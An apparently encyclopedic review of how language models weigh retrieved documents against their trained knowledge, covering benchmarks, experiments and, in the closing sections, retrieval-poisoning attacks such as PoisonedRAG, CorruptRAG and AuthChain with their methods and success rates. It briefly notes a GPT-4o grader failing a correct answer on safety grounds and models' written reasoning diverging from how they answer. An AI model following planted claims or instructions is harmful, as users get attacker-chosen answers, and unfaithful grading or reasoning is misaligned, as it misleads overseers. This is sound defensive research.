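# Resolving conflicts between in-context evidence and a language model's own knowledge

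## What does it mean for evidence to conflict with a model's own knowledge?

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it by running an enormous body of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, often billions of them, and shifting these numbers slightly after wrong predictions so that later predictions improve. Nobody enters facts by hand, but the network is better at continuing the sentence "The capital of Hungary is" if its parameters somehow encode Budapest, and after enough training they usually do. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses this sentence as its example of factual recall. Whatever a model can state from training alone, without a source in front of it, is the model's own knowledge, which researchers usually call parametric knowledge. The answer a model gives before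 it sees any source is its closed-book answer.

Evidence can conflict with a model's own knowledge only where the model has an answer stored, and that knowledge is patchy. Fouilhé and colleagues tested recall in 31 fairly small models and found that it grew with size. In the Pythia family, a set of research models, the share of correct answers rose from 13% for the smallest to 53% for the largest. Recall also varied by subject. All but the smallest models recalled capitals easily, but most of the Pythia models recalled no book authors. A model with nothing stored about a book's author may simply repeat whatever name a document supplies, and an observer could mistake this for the document overriding the model's own knowledge.

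Anyone who studies these conflicts must first establish what a model knows, and asking once is not enough. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) count a model as knowing something only if it gives the same answer under every rewording of the question and also rejects the competing answers. They use this strict test because models tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggests. The test reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it, and they treat the result as a conservative lower bound on what the model knows.

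### How documents reach a model

Context is the text a model receives while it works, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents or program outputs that the surrounding software adds. Unlike training, context doesn't change the model's parameters and affects only the current answer. Supplying a fact newer than the training data through context therefore takes less compute than training the model on it.

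The commonest way of supplying documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe its three parts: a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever turns the question and every text in the database into lists of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then scores each text by its similarity to the question and picks the top few, perhaps five or ten. The software pastes these after the question, and the model answers with all of them in view. In the notation of Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, the response is

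r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ),

where i is the instruction, q the question, p₁ to pₖ the retrieved passages, and ⊕ means joining texts end to end.

The retriever selects passages for relevance, and a false passage can be as relevant as a true one. The model receives the passages as one continuous string, in which an encyclopedia entry and a stranger's web page are both plain text. Attackers exploit the fact that many databases draw on sources where outsiders can write, such as Wikipedia, news sites or the open web.

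An agent, meaning a model that can operate other programs, gets documents by calling a tool, such as a search engine or a company database. It receives the output, known as a tool return, as further context. The system also has to decide whether to look anything up at all. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) gives an example from January 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it and got the reply "That didn't happen." That version's training data ended in September 2024, its knowledge cutoff. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR reasons that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the difference was whether the system had run a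 search.

### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts into three categories according to where the conflicting information comes from, and most later work has kept these categories.

A context-memory conflict is a disagreement between the context and the model's own knowledge. "Memory" here means only the model's parameters, which is easy to misread because many agents now keep written notes about their users and call those notes a memory. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents whose stored notes contradict their written procedures, and correctly classifies this as inter-context conflict, since both texts reach the model through its context.

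An inter-context conflict is a disagreement among the documents in the context. Such conflicts are common even when nobody is trying to deceive. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, took questions with a single definite answer, collected up to ten Google results for each, and had annotators answer the question from each result separately. For about 25% of the questions, at least two of the answers differed, and these questions had an average of 2.47 different answers. For example, a search for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album turned up 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s. When the annotators had to choose an answer, they relied most on how many results supported it, then on the source's reputation and their own common sense, and less often on the publication date.

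Not every such conflict contains an error. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types, only one of which is misinformation. Two documents can also differ because one is older or less detailed, because their writers hold different perspectives, or because the wording is ambiguous.

An intra-memory conflict is a conflict within the model's own knowledge, which leads it to answer the same question differently when the wording changes. Xu and colleagues blame mainly contradictory training data, but also the randomness that most systems use when they pick words and attempts to edit single facts in a trained model. They cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, then a leading model, was inconsistent on 13% of commonsense questions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this kind of conflict far less than context-memory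 conflict. It matters here mainly because "the model's own knowledge" contains more than one answer to some questions.

The categories also overlap in practice. If a model's closed-book answer is Everest and a search returns nine pages with Everest and one with Fuji, the Fuji page conflicts with both the model's answer and the other pages. If the search returns only the Fuji page, only the context-memory conflict remains, and no retrieved page supports the model's answer.

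### The planted case and the update case

According to Xu and colleagues, context-memory conflicts have two main causes. One is that the model's training data becomes outdated, so a newer document correctly contradicts the model. The other is that false text gets into the context, by accident or on purpose, and wrongly contradicts what the model knows.

An attacker can plant evidence that conflicts with what a model knows. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks for the highest mountain in the world. The model would answer Mount Everest from its own knowledge, but an attacker has made the system retrieve a passage in which the highest mountain is Mount Fuji.

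In the update case, a user asks who runs Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. From memory alone, the model would answer Andy Jassy, a former chief executive. A single new document correctly lists Matt Garman as chief executive since June 2024. Liu and Roth (2025) use this pair of answers in *Conflicts in Texts* to illustrate a clash between context and memory.

The two simplest rules each get one of these questions wrong. Always trusting the document gives the correct answer Garman but also the wrong answer Fuji, while always trusting the model's own knowledge gives Everest correctly but Jassy wrongly. Both failures have happened outside the laboratory. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, once suggested putting glue on pizza, an error that Xiang and colleagues attribute to unreliable pages in the index. The opposite failure occurred when the researcher Andrej Karpathy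 tried to persuade an early version of Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles from that year and it dismissed them as fabrications. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model had training data only through 2024 and at first no internet connection. The same reply would have been correct if the articles had been fabricated, as some are.

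If a rule receives only a closed-book answer and a document that contradicts it, the planted case and the update case look identical. The rule must make the same choice in both, so it will be wrong in one. To do better, it needs further information, which it has to weigh with no label identifying the case.

One possible criterion is how likely the fact is to change. Perhaps a model should give up its knowledge of who runs a company more readily than its knowledge of where a mountain is. This handles both running cases. But Zou and colleagues illustrate their attack with a planted claim that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI, which is false but has the same form as a real update. Models also don't seem to draw this distinction on their own. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) found that manipulated documents were most persuasive on facts that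 never or rarely change.

The model's confidence after reading is another possible signal for separating good documents from bad, but it is unreliable. In question-answering experiments, *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* found that correct context made models more accurate and more confident, while misleading context often made them confidently wrong. Dates and search rankings help against honest mistakes, but Xiang and colleagues don't rely on them because an attacker can manipulate both. Counting documents is also unreliable, because in the update case only one new document supports the truth, and someone who can plant one page can often plant five.

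Each of these signals has some value, because an attacker may not bother to fake all of them, and a page that is merely outdated has no attacker behind it. But a rule that relies on a single signal has the same weakness as that signal.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

So far "right" has meant "true", but that standard is wrong for some tasks. There are three different aims, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from confusing them.

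Faithfulness means that the answer follows from the document, whether or not the document is correct. The benchmark *FaithEval* tests for it with counterfactual passages, among others, and its full title asks whether a model can stay faithful even if "The Moon Is Made of Marshmallows". This is the proper aim for a summary. Someone who asks for a summary of the Fuji page needs to learn that the page has Fuji in it, and a summary that silently substitutes Everest has misreported the text. (A note that the claim is false would be welcome, as long as the reader can tell it from the summary.)

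On a strict reading, faithfulness also requires a model to decline to answer when the context lacks the necessary information. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) gives a model the same question with two nearly identical passages, only one of which contains the information needed to answer it. A perfectly faithful model answers from the sufficient passage and replies "I don't know" when given the other. If the model answers correctly when given the insufficient passage, this counts against it, because the answer may have come from its parameters.

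An answer is true if it matches the world, and truth is the natural aim for a plain factual question. The model may use the supplied text, its own knowledge, or both. An answer can be faithful but false, like "Fuji", or true but unfaithful, like "Everest" given in reply to a passage about something else. Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this difference. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) notes that accuracy scores in tests of geographic reasoning cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

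Resistance to an attacker is judged by the worst case. Xiang and colleagues define it for each question. Let a be the correct answer, let M(r′, a) score a response r′ against it, and let the attacker inject up to k′ passages with any content, in any position. The system is τ-robust if M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that such an attack can produce. For questions whose answers are simply right or wrong, τ is 1 if the answer stays correct under every attack within the limit, and 0 otherwise. Because the definition requires correctness, a system that never reads its documents has a τ of 0 on the Amazon question, where its answer is wrong whatever the attacker injects. Worst-case resistance is the aim for systems that read the open web, because a high average score doesn't protect a person whose question an attacker has targeted.

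| Aim | Typical task | Planted case | Update case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Summarising a text | Report that the text has Fuji | Report that the text has Garman |
| Truth | Answering a factual question | Everest | Garman |
| Resistance to an attacker | Reading the open web | Everest, whatever the attacker injects within the limit | Garman, even if an attacker adds a page with another name |

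Sun and colleagues show how much depends on the task by keeping the facts fixed and changing only what they asked models to do. The models had to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from their own knowledge with the passage as a distraction, or present both views. A fifth task imitated ordinary RAG, with two passages and no instruction about which source to prefer, and the researchers expected the model to point out the disagreement and discuss each answer. Telling a model which source to use did not ensure that it would do so. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, a plausible contradicting passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

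Proposed remedies conflict for the same reason. Xu and colleagues found some that train models to follow the context and others that train them to distrust it, and they trace the contradiction to a failure to separate outdated memory from misinformation. Some researchers would rather show users both answers and let them decide. That seems sensible for the Amazon question, but it is less attractive for the mountain question, where one of the two answers would be the attacker's.

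Discussions of resistance sometimes include a fourth matter, hidden commands. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* quotes a default from the first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for model behavior, which have since been revised. Under that default, models treat file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data, and any instructions inside them as information. A model that follows this rule will not obey a web page that orders it to send away someone's search history, but the rule does not settle whether the model should believe what the page says about Mount Fuji.

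Truth and resistance conflict most when there is only one document. Suppose a system guarantees that no single injected document can overturn a correct closed-book answer. The system cannot tell which of its closed-book answers are correct, so if an attacker could have written the Garman page word for word, with the same date and apparent source, the system must keep answering Jassy to uphold the guarantee. It can accept the update only if it has something the attacker could not have supplied, such as a source whose identity it can verify or more independent documents than the attacker can plant.

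## Which source do models follow by default?

Most systems have no explicit rule for handling a conflict, so a model's preference is a by-product of its training. When a recent model gets a single document that flatly contradicts what it knows, it nearly always answers from the document. The first experiments suggested that models favor their own knowledge instead, and the results differed largely because of how researchers had constructed the conflicts.

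### Two early experiments with opposite results

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. They took a question with a passage that contained its answer and replaced every mention of the answer with another name, usually of the same type. A passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 became a passage about it declaring war on Taiwan. They then asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War, with the altered passage in view. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and summed up the results in a memorization ratio:

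M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ),

where pₒ is the share of questions on which the model still gave the original answer and pₛ the share on which it gave the substitute.

Longpre and colleagues' main model, T5, often gave the original answer even when the passage had been altered to support a different one. It did so up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and up to 75% of the time after training on questions about news articles. On questions similar to the training ones, the rate rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) condenses these results into a single figure of about 47%, but the range is more informative because much of T5's tendency to ignore the passage came from its training. T5 was trained with one retrieved passage per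 question, and some of those passages didn't contain the answer. The worse the retriever was during training, the more T5 later ignored the passage. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the rate on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage left obvious clues to the original answer. If a passage makes London the capital of the United States but still mentions the Washington Monument, most of its words point to Washington. So they used newly written passages instead. They asked each of eight models a question and had it write background supporting its answer. They then showed the model that background and discarded the question if its answer changed. Next, they had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer, and used a separate classifier to check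 that the passage supported it. Finally, the model chose between its own answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

These models also tended to keep their own answers when the passages had swapped names, but they usually followed the freshly written passages. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions such as who directed a film, ChatGPT kept its own answer only 3.7% of the time after seeing two passages that contradicted it, and otherwise followed the passages (excluding a few "uncertain" replies). GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time and Google's PaLM2 15.8%. Because the same models saw both kinds of passage, this is better evidence that the kind of passage matters than a comparison between the two papers, which also used different models.

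A false passage may work when nothing in it still points to the true answer, whether or not it is well written. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a fluent false passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) made the false answer more likely in all 31 of their models. But in one mid-sized Pythia model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between a one-sentence false claim and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often had the opposite effect. Nobody has a good explanation for why irrelevant text affects the answer.

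Models behave differently when the context also contains support for their own answer. When Xie and colleagues showed one supporting and one contradicting passage, ChatGPT kept its answer 43.0% of the time and GPT-4 65.4%. With two contradicting passages and one supporting passage, GPT-4 still kept its answer about half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It also appeared when they cut a passage down to a bare answer. Shortening the contradicting passage reduced ChatGPT's use of it from 56.7% to 18.8%, but shortening the supporting passage made almost no difference. The order of the passages had little effect on GPT-4 but a large one on PaLM2, which kept its answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came second.

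For the mountain question, this suggests that a page naming Fuji is most likely to mislead the model when it is the only page. Adding a single page that names Everest could have a disproportionately large effect. But models don't always follow the documents, even when they all agree. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models still gave their memorized answer in 2% to 15% of cases after the researchers had altered every passage.

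### Commitment, popularity and instructions

Jeripity Venkata argues that the earlier results look contradictory because they come from three different situations: the model sees one document by itself, sees it after its own answer has already come up, or has instructions about which source to use. To compare these situations, Jeripity Venkata split 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, a program picked a random wrong answer from names of the right type and put it into one confident sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The real director is Gus Trikonis. The experiment used 9,970 calls to five models current in the spring of 2026.

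In the simplest condition, the model saw the false sentence and then the question. In the commitment condition, the model's closed-book answer appeared in the conversation as its earlier reply, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed and supplied the false sentence. In a further test on 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The figures below are the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

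| Model | Sentence alone | After committing | After committing: obscure subjects | After committing: popular subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
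| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

The first column is less alarming given that the models didn't know many of the answers. Without any document, GPT-5.5 got 62.0% of the questions right, Claude 52.0% and DeepSeek 39.6%, so the false sentence often replaced one wrong answer with another. But some models adopted the false answer almost as often when they knew the right one. In a variant where the user's message only reminded the model of what it had said, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had got right and 98.3% of those it had got wrong. For Llama, the figures were 56.6% and 83.0%.

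That reminder had much less effect on GPT-5.5 and Claude than an actual earlier turn in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the models treating the reminder as just more text from the user. System designers might therefore make a model harder to mislead by first asking it for a closed-book answer and leaving that answer in the conversation. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the message in the commitment condition also included a warning that a new source disagreed. DeepSeek's low figure also needs care, because the model gave neither answer about a quarter of the time, so it held on to its own answer in only about a fifth of cases.

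Popularity had a clear effect after commitment. With each roughly 2.7-fold increase in a subject's page views (one unit on a natural-log scale), the odds of a model adopting the false answer fell by 31% to 40%. For Gemini, the effect was small and disappeared under some ways of counting evasive replies. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, but its results table shows that this is the rate for obscure ones.) Fouilhé and colleagues found that only 17 of their 31 models relied more on memory for frequently mentioned countries, and they found no such relation in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

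Part of the popularity effect may be an effect of plausibility. Picking wrong answers at random produces some absurd ones, which a model can notice more easily if it knows the subject well. Jeripity Venkata found one sentence that named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and another that named John Farrow, a film director who died decades before the series began, as the director of *Breaking Bad*. Leaving out all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence weakened the popularity effect but didn't remove it. The main analysis also didn't adjust for whether the model knew the answer, what type of question it was, or how well known the wrong answer was. Longpre and colleagues had already seen signs that models are more likely to resist absurd answers. When they replaced a number or date with a name on questions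 like those in training, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time.

Most PopQA questions also concern settled facts, such as who wrote a book. Jeripity Venkata checked whether models resisted less on subjects whose entries in Wikidata, a public database, had changed often, and found no effect once the analysis included popularity. But frequent edits to a film's entry are poor evidence that its director could change. The experiment therefore has little bearing on questions whose answers can change, such as who runs Amazon Web Services.

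Instructions had the largest effect. All five models answered only from the document every time they were told to. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rejected most of the false sentences, but DeepSeek still accepted most of them. Jeripity Venkata therefore suggests that a standing instruction to check unverified sources might offer some protection, but notes that nobody had tested this against an attacker.

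Telling a model which source to use makes it rely more on that source, but the results of Sun and colleagues suggest that the other source still influences the answer. When they told GPT-5.2 to use its own knowledge, its accuracy still collapsed if the passage beside the question was plausible. Accuracy recovered to 71.8% when they rewrote the passages to be implausible. The plausible passages were genuine texts that supported a different answer, which is much closer to what a competent attacker would write than a sentence with a random name in it. The model's own knowledge also interfered when it had to answer from the passage alone. It scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with what it knew.

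Smaller changes to the prompt can matter almost as much. Sun and colleagues compared passages that explained why the model's view was wrong with passages that only repeated the same text to reach the same length. Repetition increased reliance on the context about as much as the explanations did, and the remaining errors tended to favor the answer that appeared more often. Fouilhé and colleagues shifted one model's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points just by rewording the question, for example by opening it with "Of course". A figure like 99.1% therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

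### Real documents and surface features

These experiments mostly used text that researchers or models had made up. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) instead took questions that a model had answered wrongly without documents and gave it a genuine passage containing the right answer. This tests the update case and assumes perfect retrieval. Three models, all now old, kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

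When models kept their own wrong answer despite a passage that contradicted it, that answer often appeared somewhere in the passage. For example, one model answered that Beyoncé was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. It kept that answer after being given a passage in which Coldplay headlined and Beyoncé was a guest. To test whether the mention was responsible, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept from 1.4% to 12.5%. The finding fits the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues reported in models, but here the supporting "evidence" was only the answer, labeled as unrelated.

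*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gathered web pages that gave opposing answers to contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, and looked for features of the pages whose answers models adopted. A page's relevance to the question mattered far more than its style. Scientific references, a confident tone and more information had no effect or a slightly negative one. Adding a line at the top of a page to say that the text was about the question made models adopt the page's answer substantially more often, even though the line adds no evidence and anyone who controls the page can write it.

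The evidence is mixed on whether assertive wording makes models follow the context more. Jeripity Venkata reports that *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found this effect in controlled tests, but a 2025 study by Hagström and colleagues found almost no such relation in real documents. This is a reason to be cautious about other effects that researchers have seen only in artificial text.

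Even a document that doesn't answer the question can displace the model's own knowledge. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage with questions it had previously answered, it replied "uncertain" 72.0% of the time and gave its earlier answer only 9.8% of the time. Llama2-7B did worse, choosing an irrelevant answer in 92.4% of cases. A bad search result can thus keep a system from giving a correct answer even when nobody has planted false information, and an agent faces the same risk whenever a tool returns something useless.

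### How sure the model is

It would be sensible for a model to keep to what it knows well and defer to the context on what it half-remembers, and there is some evidence that models do this. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Llama's correct answers were harder to dislodge than its wrong ones, although the prediction had been the reverse. Jeripity Venkata reasons that a correct answer usually indicates a fact the model has stored well. But GPT-5.5 and Claude showed no clear difference either way, and Sun and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which stronger models favored their own wrong answers over the context.

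When Longpre and colleagues altered passages from T5's training questions, the model became less confident in its answer in roughly three quarters of cases. They suggest that a system could decline to answer when confidence drops, but point out that this only replaces wrong answers with missing ones. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, found that when Llama2-7B accepted a false answer from a single passage, it usually gave that answer a probability of at least 95%. That confidence reflected the passage, so a system has to measure the model's prior confidence before showing it any passage.

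### Memory heads and context heads

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the place where the model is working out the next one. A 2024 study by Jin and colleagues identified memory heads, which mainly pass on recalled facts, and context heads, which mainly pass on facts from the text. This suggested weakening the memory heads when the model should rely on the document and the context heads when it should rely on its own knowledge.

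More recently, however, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found heads that contribute to both sources at once, and showed how ordinary training encourages them to form. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary of this work, a head can also switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the effect of adjusting several heads together is not simply the sum of their separate effects. Disabling a "memory head" found with one set of prompts may therefore have no benefit, or the opposite effect, on another.

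Fouilhé and colleagues also examined at which layer the choice becomes visible. They converted the model's intermediate state after each layer into a provisional prediction and compared the probabilities of the two answers. In every model family, the gap became decisive only in the second half of the network. This narrows the search for the components that make the choice, but it doesn't identify them or provide a dependable way to control the choice. Other methods intervene even later, by adjusting the probabilities from which the system picks each word.

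### Following a source and being right

Nearly all of these experiments measure which source a model followed, but whether it should have followed a document depends on whether the document was right. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment every document was false, so Claude was easy to mislead when it followed them 99.1% of the time. Kortukov and colleagues used only documents with the right answer, so an equally high rate would have been close to ideal.

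The memorization ratio has problems of its own. As *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* points out, a low ratio may include questions to which the model never knew the answer. The ratio also leaves out replies that match neither source, which can be numerous. On average, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of Kortukov and colleagues' cases and gave the correct one in 77.0%. In most of the rest, it switched to a different wrong answer even though the context contained the correct one.

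Accuracy alone doesn't show which source a model followed either. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use the term context compliance for cases where retrieved text determines the answer even though it conflicts with the model's own knowledge. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and supplied the most common misconception as the only retrieved text. With an ordinary RAG prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 15.0% correctly, but they didn't run the same questions without the text, so some of the errors may have been the model's own. In another of their tests, Gemini scored 63.0% with passages they had deliberately corrupted and only 44.7% with no passage, probably because the corrupted passages still contained useful clues.

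To find out which source determined the model's answer, Chen and colleagues had it write down the answer in the text, its own answer, any difference between them and the premise that caused it, and then a decision. This raised accuracy on the TruthfulQA questions to 62.0%, but lowered it on clean passages from 84.9% to 67.2%. They then inserted a statement into the written reasoning that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy on the corrupted passages dropped from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models barely changed, even though writing out the steps had improved their answers too, which suggests that, at least for those models, the written reasoning is weak evidence of how they reached the answer.

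The same conflict can arise again when researchers use a language model as the grader. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether answers matched a reference, and it agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other. In one case, a model had correctly reported a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to check for a match.

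*ClashEval* (2024) separates conflicts in which only the model was right from those in which only the context was right. When the context was right, Claude Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, followed it 90.1% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 90.3% of the time. When the model was right, Claude Opus kept its answer 58.5% of the time and GPT-4o only 32.7%. Both models could tell correct context from incorrect context to some extent, and they differed greatly only when the context was wrong.

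Whether that skill is worth having depends on how often the context is right. If it is right in a fraction p of conflicts, and the model in the rest, Claude Opus has an accuracy of

0.901p + 0.585(1 − p),

whereas a system that always copies the context has an accuracy of p. Claude Opus does better only while p is below about 0.86, and for GPT-4o the threshold is about 0.77. With a well-kept database, then, simple copying could beat either model's judgment. An attacker who fills the context for one question with planted text brings p to zero for that question. On the same figures, Claude Opus would then be right 58.5% of the time, GPT-4o 32.7%, and the copying system never.

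## How do attackers exploit these conflicts?

If an attacker fills the context with planted text, the model has nothing true to copy from it, but few attackers can count on doing this. An attacker's chance of success depends on what they can write, whether the system retrieves it, how many genuine documents appear beside it, and what they know about any defence. Security researchers call a set of assumptions about these factors a threat model.

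### What the attacker can do

In the usual threat model, the attacker picks a question and a false answer in advance, then adds documents to the database that the system searches. These documents can enter through public sources such as Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues add that an insider could plant them in a company's private database. The attacker can't alter the user's question, the retriever or the model. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the attacker can't delete or change honest documents. The attacker doesn't need to predict the user's exact words. In *One Shot Dominance* (2025), rewording the questions changed the attack success rate against GPT-4 by at most five percentage points.

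To succeed, a planted document must rank among the retriever's top few results, and the model must then adopt its answer. Zou and colleagues tested texts designed to meet only one of these conditions. On Natural Questions, texts that the retriever always returned but that contained no answer succeeded 3% of the time. Texts written only to steer the model, which the retriever never returned, succeeded 2% of the time.

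Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, distinguish four levels:

- Level 0: the attacker doesn't know that there is a defence.
- Level 1: the attacker knows its design but not its settings.
- Level 2: the attacker also knows which model inspects the documents.
- Level 3: the attacker knows everything, including the filter's thresholds and the model's closed-book answer.

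Their own filter cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions to 3% at level 0, but at level 1 the rate was 32%, or 15% with an extra check. They didn't test levels 2 and 3. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless we also know what the attacker knew.

### False claims and planted instructions

A planted document can contain a false claim, such as "Mount Fuji is the highest mountain", or an instruction, such as an order to answer "Fuji" whatever the other documents contain. Planting instructions is known as prompt injection. A rule for weighing evidence helps only with false claims, because an instruction is not evidence. The system should not follow instructions it finds in documents. Otherwise, a web page could defeat even a sound rule by telling the model to stop applying it.

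Defences against planted instructions don't carry over to planted false claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a language model to screen retrieved texts for attacks. It caught 95% of planted instructions, and that attack's success rate fell to 6%. It caught only 10% of their planted false claims, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time, and in that test it also flagged about a fifth of the honest texts. This is unsurprising, because a false claim has the same form as a true one and contains no commands for a detector to find.

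The boundary between claims and instructions is not always clear. Zhang and colleagues' texts also include the claim that other documents are out of date, which is close to an instruction to ignore them. But it is still a claim, and it would be true if the text were reporting a real update.

### Five documents per question

Zou and colleagues published the founding result, an attack called PoisonedRAG, in February 2024. They tested it on 100 questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and MS-MARCO (which uses web pages). For each question, they planted five texts in a database of between 2.7 and 8.8 million, and the system retrieved five. With PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO, although the attacker had no access to the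 retriever or the model. The planted texts didn't change the answers to 1,000 other questions, so an operator would not have detected the attack by testing the system on ordinary questions.

These rates describe a context with almost no honest documents in it, since roughly nine in ten or more of the retrieved texts were planted. Zou and colleagues also varied the mix. On Natural Questions, with five texts in view, success rose as follows:

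| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

Even one false text among five worked about half the time.

Retrieving more documents dilutes the planted ones, but how much this helps is unclear. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts instead of five, with five still planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. Bin Munir and colleagues used the same numbers of texts with GPT-3.5 and found success rates of 87% on HotpotQA and 67% and 64% on the other two collections. The difference in models may explain part of the gap. Bin Munir and colleagues also searched only a subset of Wikipedia, where the retriever found few of the relevant genuine passages, so most of the 45 extra documents may not have contained the answer.

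The scoring also inflates some results slightly. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply. For example, they counted GPT-4's reply that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in ours. When they checked GPT-4's replies by hand, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

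### One document per question

Planting five texts per question takes effort and makes discovery more likely, so later researchers tried planting only one. CorruptRAG, an April 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues, succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across four GPT models and the same three collections when one of the five retrieved texts was planted. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 83% when limited to one text and given the same restricted access.

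The two attacks differed more when the researchers added extra honest texts to the context. On Natural Questions, the success rate of PoisonedRAG, which simply states a false claim, dropped from 69% to 14%. Both versions of CorruptRAG, which also dismisses the honest evidence as outdated, still succeeded about 80% of the time.

*One Shot Dominance* followed in May 2025 with an attack called AuthChain, which adds claims of institutional backing and recent dates. It succeeded on 74% to 90% of questions across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It succeeded less often when the question came at the end of a longer conversation on the same subject. With GPT-3.5, its success rate on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61%, perhaps because the earlier turns supported the correct answer.

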